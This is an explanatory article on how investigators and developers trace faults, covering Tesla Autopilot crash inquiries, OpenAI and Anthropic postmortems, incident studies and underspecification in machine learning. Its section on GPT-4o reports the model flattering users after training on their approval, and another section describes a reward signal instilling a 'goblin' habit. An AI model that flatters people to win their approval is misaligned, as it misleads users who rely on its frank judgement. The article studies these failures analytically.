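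In the frontal crashes, NHTSA focused on the drivers. For 109 of these crashes, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA could measure drivers' reactions before impact in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

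NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot very freely but had only a weak system for keeping them engaged. In its closing document, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

The cars themselves also failed to react to objects that had been in plain view for ten seconds. NHTSA attributed such crashes to situations beyond what Autopilot could detect or plan for, but did not explain why particular objects fell outside those limits. This was sensible for a regulator, because better supervision could prevent many crashes regardless of what the software had missed. It also meant NHTSA could establish a defect without finding an internal cause.

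Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for all of its models with Autopilot, just over two million cars. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. Tesla's description of the update, quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, includes suspending Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Tesla had updated 98.6% of the cars by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

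NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. In April 2024 it opened a query after updated cars had 20 crashes of the same types and preliminary tests raised concerns (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made related software changes outside the recall. The agency does not appear to have announced a result. The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but without figures for how far the updated cars had driven, nobody can tell whether it reduced the crash rate.

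### Poor visibility and traffic violations

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs when sun glare, fog or other conditions limit the view of the road. It had reports of four crashes at the time. By March 2026 it had reports of nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was also examining whether six more crashes were related, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

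This inquiry examines the software more closely than the Autopilot inquiry did. When Tesla stopped using radar, it introduced a system meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether this system detects the problem and warns drivers early enough for them to respond. At 65 mph a car travels about 95 feet every second, so even a correct warning is nearly useless if it comes one second before impact.

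The analysis could show that the warning system failed in particular crashes, and in what conditions, but it might still not explain how the driving software interpreted a foggy image. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Electrek notes that NHTSA thinks Tesla may be under-reporting them. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). No decision on a recall appears to have followed.

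In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The agency has closed another inquiry, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Cars using the feature had hit garage doors, gates and parked vehicles at low speed, but nobody was hurt, and Tesla had updated the software, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

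### Who was driving in Katy and Vineland?

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside it. Local authorities first reported that the car's driver assistance was engaged. The driver said he was making a food delivery, turned on FSD while he changed the music, and then passed out.

The NTSB's preliminary findings describe a different sequence. The driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode FSD, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). He did not touch the brake in the final minutes. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, had posted much the same account on X in June. The woman's family has sued the driver and Tesla, and prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter.

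The two versions may conflict less than they appear to. If the driver did pass out, FSD could have been steering at that moment and his foot could have overridden it afterwards. NTSB has not explained why he pressed the pedal. In March 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall 2.26 million Teslas over unintended acceleration. CNA reports that the agency found no evidence of a defect, which makes a fault in the car seem less likely but does not settle what happened in this crash.

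Investigators could also ask whether the car had detected that its driver was no longer supervising. Tesla has a good reason to let the accelerator override the software, since drivers use it to cancel phantom braking, but the override is dangerous when an unconscious driver's foot is pressing the pedal.

Two months later, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road. It crossed the grass median, struck a tree and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. State police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to Tesla's federal filing, which lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla has redacted other data in the filing. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported more filings with an engaged system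 and redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

"Engaged" does not necessarily mean that the software was steering at impact. Lambert explains that a federal order requires manufacturers to report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in that time. If the label in the filing follows the same rule, it could apply to a car that steered itself off the road or to one whose driver had overridden the system 20 seconds earlier. It might also apply to the Katy crash, depending on when the driver pressed the pedal.

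The police account and the filing could therefore both be accurate. To decide between the possibilities, an investigator would need the pedal position, the torque on the steering wheel and the exact time the system was last in control. The public learned the pedal position in the Katy crash within weeks because a Tesla executive posted it, but no comparable details are public for Vineland. Tesla can thus publicise evidence that clears its software while similar evidence about other crashes stays hidden, though this doesn't show that the missing data would embarrass the company.

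### Tesla's defence and its safety statistics

Tesla has consistently held that drivers are responsible for supervising its cars. It said the Mountain View crash could only have happened if the driver "was not paying attention to the road", as quoted in Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. That is plausible, since he had corrected the same error twice before. The NTSB agreed that his inattention was a cause, but it also named the software's steering as one. In 2025, a Florida jury also divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in the Benavides case, over another fatal Autopilot crash.

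Tesla also points to its safety record. It publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar explosive device fired. NHTSA found gaps in this data, including crashes on Autopilot, some severe, that the cars had not reported to Tesla. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data when one of these devices has fired.

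Crash rates depend heavily on which crashes are counted. Airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. At that rate, a group of cars with one police-recorded crash per million miles would have only one airbag crash per 5.6 million miles. Comparing its airbag crashes with another group's police-recorded crashes would make the cars seem more than five times safer than they are.

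The type of road can distort the comparison as well. Tesla intended Autosteer for divided highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary streets, so Autopilot's crash rate would be lower than the average for all roads even if the software added no safety. A crash rate also measures the car and its driver together. The Mountain View driver's trips on 27 February and 19 March ended without a crash because he steered away from the gore himself, and both would count in Autopilot's favour.

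Comparing raw crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla. Most other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly when customers make claims, so Tesla may hear about crashes that its competitors would miss. NHTSA said it therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of counts. It also looked at how individual crashes happened, including how long each hazard was visible, and concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of them.

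### Which causes investigators have established

The sequence of events in the Mountain View crash is known almost to the tenth of a second. The error has been traced to the vision software, but its origin in Tesla's data or training is unknown, and the faded line and the sun are only "potential" explanations. The loss of radar is also only a "potential" cause of phantom braking. In Katy, if NTSB's preliminary findings hold, the final acceleration came from the driver pressing the accelerator, not from the software. The sequence of events in the Vineland crash is mostly unpublished.

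The organisational cause of many Autopilot crashes is much better established than the deeper technical causes. Tesla released a system that needed constant supervision without an adequate way to ensure that drivers provided it, and the company came close to acknowledging this in its recall filing. No public evidence shows that the technical causes cannot be found. Tesla has the software and whatever training data and recordings it has kept, but it has not published an attempt to reproduce the turn at Mountain View.

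## How did developers trace faults in ChatGPT and Claude?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have been more open than Tesla about some of their faults. Each has published postmortems explaining what failed and why. Their engineers had the models, the training records and the surrounding code, so they could run tests that no outsider can, and they also decided what to publish.

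### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, was among them, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy*. One user jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

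By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Finding the cause was harder, because the update combined many changes. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account that OpenAI published within days, lists changes to how feedback was used, ChatGPT's memory of its users and how recent its data was, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

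An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63. Raising approval's share to 20% leaves the frank answer ahead, at 0.72 to 0.66. Making two such changes raises the share to 30%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68, so training makes flattery more likely.

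OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Engineers could test it by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, or with every combination of changes. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight versions, and the update had more than three changes. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

The update did well in evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. But OpenAI had also used approval from users to train the model, so a trial that measured approval would give a good result whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

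The main outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the channel suggests that some staff had identified the problem quite precisely.

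The investigation also raises a problem for OpenAI's explanation, because the changes made in April cannot explain why the restored version, from late March, was already too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not tie these cases to the April version, which was in full use for only a few days.

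### Three faults at once in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

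The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set these servers up for a coming version with a larger context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted.

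On 25 August a wrong setting on servers running Claude began to corrupt its output. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random, ignoring the least likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes left out the most probable token when it ran on one type of chip. They added a workaround while they looked for the cause.

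The cause was rounding. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format. Around 0.3, 16-bit numbers are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3009 round to the same number, but they stay different in 32 bits. Two steps of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program could drop the most probable token.

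In late August 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For some models and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a chip handles together), this method returned completely wrong results. The bug behaved differently depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

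Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug and sent it to the compiler's developers. The engineers confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive search, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's benchmarks had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Because there were several faults at once, an engineer who corrected one would still have seen complaints coming in, and could have wrongly concluded that the corrected fault had nothing to do with the decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the traffic change made that day.

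Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality when demand is high. Outsiders have no way to check this, although they could confirm some of the faults. Anyone could see a Thai word in an English answer, and the compiler's developers could run the test program themselves. The postmortem also does not explain why servers set up for long texts gave worse answers to short ones.

### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

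In March 2026 users began to complain about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As before, the company found three causes that affected different users at different times, and it described them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

One of them was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model had sometimes taken so long that the program seemed frozen. Based on internal tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse work and much shorter waits, and it explained the change in a notice in the product. Most users kept the new default, but enough of them complained that Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

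The caching fault went unexplained for a while. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use at the next step. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude Code then carried on working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic thinks the same bug also used up customers' allowances faster than expected, because the program could no longer reuse stored text.

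The bug had got past human and automated review and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One, a change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but the postmortem gives no figure for Opus 4.7's false alarms on sound code.

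The remaining cause was a line in the system prompt. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and did counterfactual tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

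The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tasks in the evaluation, which Anthropic does not give. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, so a single three-point drop could easily be chance. With 20,000 tasks, the standard deviation would be under half a point, and a three-point drop would be convincing. Both models fell by the same amount, which makes chance less likely, but engineers who run many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by luck. Withdrawing the line was a sensible precaution even if the drop was due to chance.

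Outsiders could check more here than in the earlier cases, because some users had kept records of their sessions. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the model reads a file or runs a command. She found that Claude now more often edited code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that these symptoms fit the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's postmortem does not confirm all of her claims.

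Other users doubted Anthropic's motives. One argued that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money and that "latency" was an excuse. Another claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats that user's success with a workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. However, one person's experience is weak evidence, and the user's claim about the prompt conflicts with the postmortem.

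### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's most complete diagnosis is of a harmless habit its models had developed of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a particular reward signal.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, while checking the new GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher who had seen the word in a few responses asked staff to include it in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

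A few months later, the creatures appeared far more often in GPT-5.4's responses, and people outside OpenAI started guessing why. A commenter in the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* suggested that such metaphors express a complicated idea in one word, as when engineers talk about gremlins in a machine. The guess was reasonable, but OpenAI had data that could narrow down the possible causes.

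OpenAI first looked at which ChatGPT responses mentioned goblins. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response of any other kind. If the models had simply picked up an internet trend, or used the metaphor because it was useful, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

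In the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously, which could explain some whimsy. But the parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins, and a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations that did not use the prompt.

OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the habit had grown from one model to the next. Its staff compared answers a model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its other answers to the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task was important because some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores for other reasons.

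The comparison does not settle whether the signal was rewarding the word "goblin" or playfulness in general, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again could separate the two. If the scores fell, the signal was rewarding the word itself. OpenAI reports no such test, and it does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores.

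OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. To see whether the reward could explain those too, the company measured how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the prompt. Both rates increased by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had tripled with the prompt, it would have roughly tripled without it, though from a lower starting point. This suggests that the model had learned a general habit, which the prompt only made stronger.

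The habit may also have spread through later training, because developers often use a model's answers as training examples. If a reward makes goblins more common in those answers, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the habit could have spread this way, but not how much of it did.

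OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after its first count of creature words, and their use fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which shows that the habit could survive without the Nerdy prompt.

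OpenAI dealt with the habit in GPT-5.5 by instructing Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins or other such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was in a file the company had made public. Outsiders could also confirm the habit itself. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, published a chart of creature words in successive GPT models, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The same post describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of the models in simple one-question chats, since a habit that is obvious in millions of conversations can be hard to find in a few dozen.

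Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the reward signal, though researchers can test the general idea on their own models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a goblin experiment that trains a model under one system prompt and tests it under others, including an empty prompt and one that forbids talk of goblins. Such an experiment can show whether habits spread between prompts, but not that this happened in GPT-5.4. The best test would be for OpenAI to train two versions of the model that differ only in the suspect reward. A later model that didn't talk about goblins would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI changed the reward and the training data together.

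### What the postmortems have in common

| Fault | What tests showed before release | Time from release to fix | What stayed uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Good evaluations and a favourable user trial; some testers uneasy | 4 days until the rollback began | Which changes mattered, and why the March version also flattered users |
| Three faults in Claude, 2025 | No decline on benchmarks | 30 days for misrouting, 8 for corrupted output, 9 or more for the compiler fault | Whether the compiler fault affected Sonnet 4 |
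| Decline of Claude Code, 2026 | Slightly worse work at medium effort; no sign of the other two problems | 34 days for reasoning effort, 15 for caching, 4 for the prompt | How much each change contributed |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | No evaluation or training measure pointed to the cause | About 4 months from the first count to the end of the Nerdy personality | Whether the reward favoured the word or a playful style |

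User complaints helped start each investigation. The quickest fix was for GPT-4o, because OpenAI could go back to an earlier version before it had a full explanation. Going back was less useful against the goblins, which had built up over several models and got into the training data.

All of these accounts come from the companies whose products failed. Journalists and users confirmed many of the symptoms and a few of the decisions, but they could not inspect the reward scores or routing records. The companies also chose which faults to write about. Engineers have little to write in a postmortem about a fault they never explained, so published postmortems probably make diagnosis look more successful than it is.

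### Larger samples of incidents

In their Microsoft study, Chen and colleagues classified the causes of serious incidents and also compared a larger set, made up of hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services and an equal number in other cloud services. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

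The "people" who found 38.3% of the faults include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Part of the gap may be due to the age of the services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Those monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. The data come from one company and end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

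But some of the difference probably comes from the faults themselves. A monitor can easily count requests that fail or take too long, but it counts a fluent answer with a mistake in it as a success unless something checks the content. Chen and colleagues found existing checks costly and not fully effective. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers may be unable to detect some incidents until the people affected report them.

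A newer study, *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), focuses on answers that look normal but are wrong. It examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model, with 97 drawn from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while every automatic check reported that it was healthy. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, while crashes took 12 minutes.

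One company's system used a collection of documents to answer questions. Its search component turned the documents and the questions into lists of numbers, then chose the documents whose numbers were closest to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the documents' numbers with a different model, but the search component kept using the old model for questions. The average similarity score dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days until a user complained. Each component was working, and the cause was easy to understand once somebody checked how they fitted together.

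Paul and Nandy also inserted faults into a test system with six components. Checks on the quality of what one component passed to the next caught 73% of the silent failures. This shows that monitors can check for more than crashes, but the test used only one artificial system and faults the researchers chose.

The paper's sample of real incidents also has limits. The company incidents come from a small number of organisations, and the public ones are skewed towards two popular toolkits. A few very long cases could have raised the average of 4.2 days, and the paper gives no median. At least one example is doubtful: a program that reportedly dropped results because a threshold of 0.85 had become 0.85000000000000001. In the usual 64-bit format, computers store both as the same number, so an ordinary comparison would have treated them as equal.

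Chen and colleagues left out incidents without a documented root cause when they classified causes, and Paul and Nandy did the same, so neither study shows how often engineers fail to find the cause.

### Which causes the developers established

Anthropic traced most of its faults to a routing error, a wrong setting, a compiler bug, a caching bug and a default that it had changed on purpose. The compiler bug remains only a "potential" cause of trouble in Sonnet 4, and the evidence that the line in the system prompt was at fault is hard to judge without knowing the size of the evaluation. All of these problems looked to users as if the model had become less capable, although Anthropic had not changed the model's weights.

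OpenAI made a strong case for the origin of the goblins, even without a retraining test. It still describes its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery only as "potential". It did not publish an internal cause for either behaviour, such as which features of the model's weights produced it, and none of the four postmortems mentions tools for looking inside a model. OpenAI could remove a reward signal or restore an older version without knowing the internal cause.

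The organisational causes are mostly clear, because the companies admitted them. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts and had no pre-release test for flattery. Anthropic relied on evaluations that missed problems its users could see, and in 2026 too few of its staff were using the same version of Claude Code as its customers.

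## Why is the cause of an error hard to find in a learned model?

Full access to a learned model does not guarantee that engineers can find the cause of an error, partly because of how training works and partly because of how companies run the finished models. Anthropic's engineers had all the weights and code for their service but still took weeks to separate the faults that had degraded Claude's answers in 2025. OpenAI has not shown which of its changes made GPT-4o flatter its users.

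### Entanglement

Suppose an ice-cream seller forecasts each day's sales from two thermometers on her roof, A and B. B reads two degrees too high, but she doesn't know that. She trains a small model on last summer's figures, and it learns to predict sales as 5 × A + 5 × B − 10. On a 25-degree day, A reads 25 and B reads 27, so the model forecasts 250 cones, which is about right.

Over the winter a technician repairs B. On the next 25-degree day both thermometers read 25, and the model forecasts 240 cones. The repair made the forecast worse, but anyone who inspects the thermometers will find no fault in either. If the seller instead throws B away and retrains the model, the weight on A doubles from 5 to 10, although A has not changed.

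*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this property entanglement. The paper draws on experience at Google and sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which covers training settings and the choice of data as well as inputs. In one of its examples, a shop switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its database, and a model keeps using them. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions go wrong.

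Entanglement can also occur between separate models. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving the first changes what people click on, and the second then learns from those clicks. Neither team has changed the other's system, so neither has an obvious reason to look there for the cause of an error.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives a more recent example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). When developers train a language model with a reward signal, one program typically has the model write answers and another adjusts the weights according to the answers' scores. Both programs hold the same weights, but they round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same words. When the company didn't correct for this mismatch, the model's reward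 collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company applied a correction, and also when it instead made both programs do identical arithmetic. The company reports only one run of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show how common such collapses are. But an engineer who saw only the collapse would probably have suspected the data or the reward before the rounding.

Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by retraining the model with one change left out at a time. This works if the failure requires several changes together, as OpenAI believes GPT-4o's flattery did. But if either of two changes is enough to cause the failure, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so neither appears to be a cause.

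### Underspecification

Training a model twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. Developers rarely care which seed they use, because the resulting models tend to get nearly the same test score.

They may still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a formal definition. Let F be the set of models that a training process could choose from, and let R(f) be the average error of a model f on data like the training data. Some models in F have an error at or very near the minimum. They form a smaller set, F\*, which one can write as

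F\* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest possible error and ε is a small tolerance. The process is underspecified if F\* contains many different models. The usual test uses examples that the developer kept back from the training data, so it measures R(f) and cannot tell the members of F\* apart. On other kinds of data their errors may differ widely, and which of them the developer gets is a matter of luck.

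D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. A forecaster can estimate only this difference from the early case counts. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts less than 5%. More early case counts would not help much to distinguish them. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

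The researchers then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common model for recognising objects in photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, ImageNet, the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

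Making the photographs too bright did not have this effect, as the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger model trained on far more images did much better on pixelated photographs, scoring 55.5%, and its copies varied less on them. They still varied by 1.9 points when the researchers reduced the contrast.

The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start of the last training stage. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a model that identifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers had examined several skin types and called the result exploratory.

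This study dates from 2020, and repeating it on a current chatbot would be expensive because it would mean training the whole model dozens of times. The nearest recent evidence is the experiment with warmer language models in the *International AI Safety Report*. The researchers trained those models to be warmer on purpose, so the result shows that benchmarks can miss a large difference in behaviour, but not that chance alone would produce one.

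Underspecification limits what an investigator can learn about the cause of a failure. She might retrain a model with 20 other random seeds and find that the failure appears in only three of the copies. She would then know that the training data allowed the failure but didn't make it inevitable, and that the seed determined whether it appeared. This explanation would be true, but it would satisfy few of the people harmed by the failure.

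### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. The apple-grading machine may have done this by learning to associate shine with rot. The shortcut does no damage, and may even improve the test score, until a distribution shift means the cue no longer accompanies the right answer.

D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink. Surgeons had marked the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer. The ink could even reflect things a surgeon knew about the patient that didn't show in the photograph. A model that didn't use the ink would therefore have scored worse on the test. But a clinic that uses the model before a surgeon has assessed the lesion will give it photographs without ink.

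In the ink case, the training data push every good model towards the shortcut. In other cases, a model can learn to solve the task properly or by a shortcut, and which one it learns depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues measured a shortcut of this kind in BERT, a language model from Google. They trained five copies of BERT with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. All did about equally well on the standard test.

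The researchers then gave the models pairs of sentences such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and the same pairs with "a man" in place of "a woman". A model that ignored gender would give both versions of a pair the same similarity score. Across many professions, the researchers checked how closely each model's preference for "woman" or "man" followed the percentage of workers in that job in the United States who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and this variation came from the seeds. Since the correlation was never near zero, every model had probably learned some of the stereotype from the texts.

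Investigators can narrow down the cause of a failure by comparing copies of a model trained with different random seeds. If all the copies share the failure, its origin is probably in the data or the design of the training. If only some copies have it, cleaning the data may be the wrong remedy, or at least an incomplete one.

A drop in accuracy makes it easier to tell that the data have changed than to tell which shortcut a model relied on. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and arrangements. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged only 25.9% on it, compared with 75.9% on ImageNet. (ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's categories, so the two scores are not exactly comparable.) Evidently the models had relied on something that the new photographs lacked, but the score does not show whether it was the background, the angle or the lighting.

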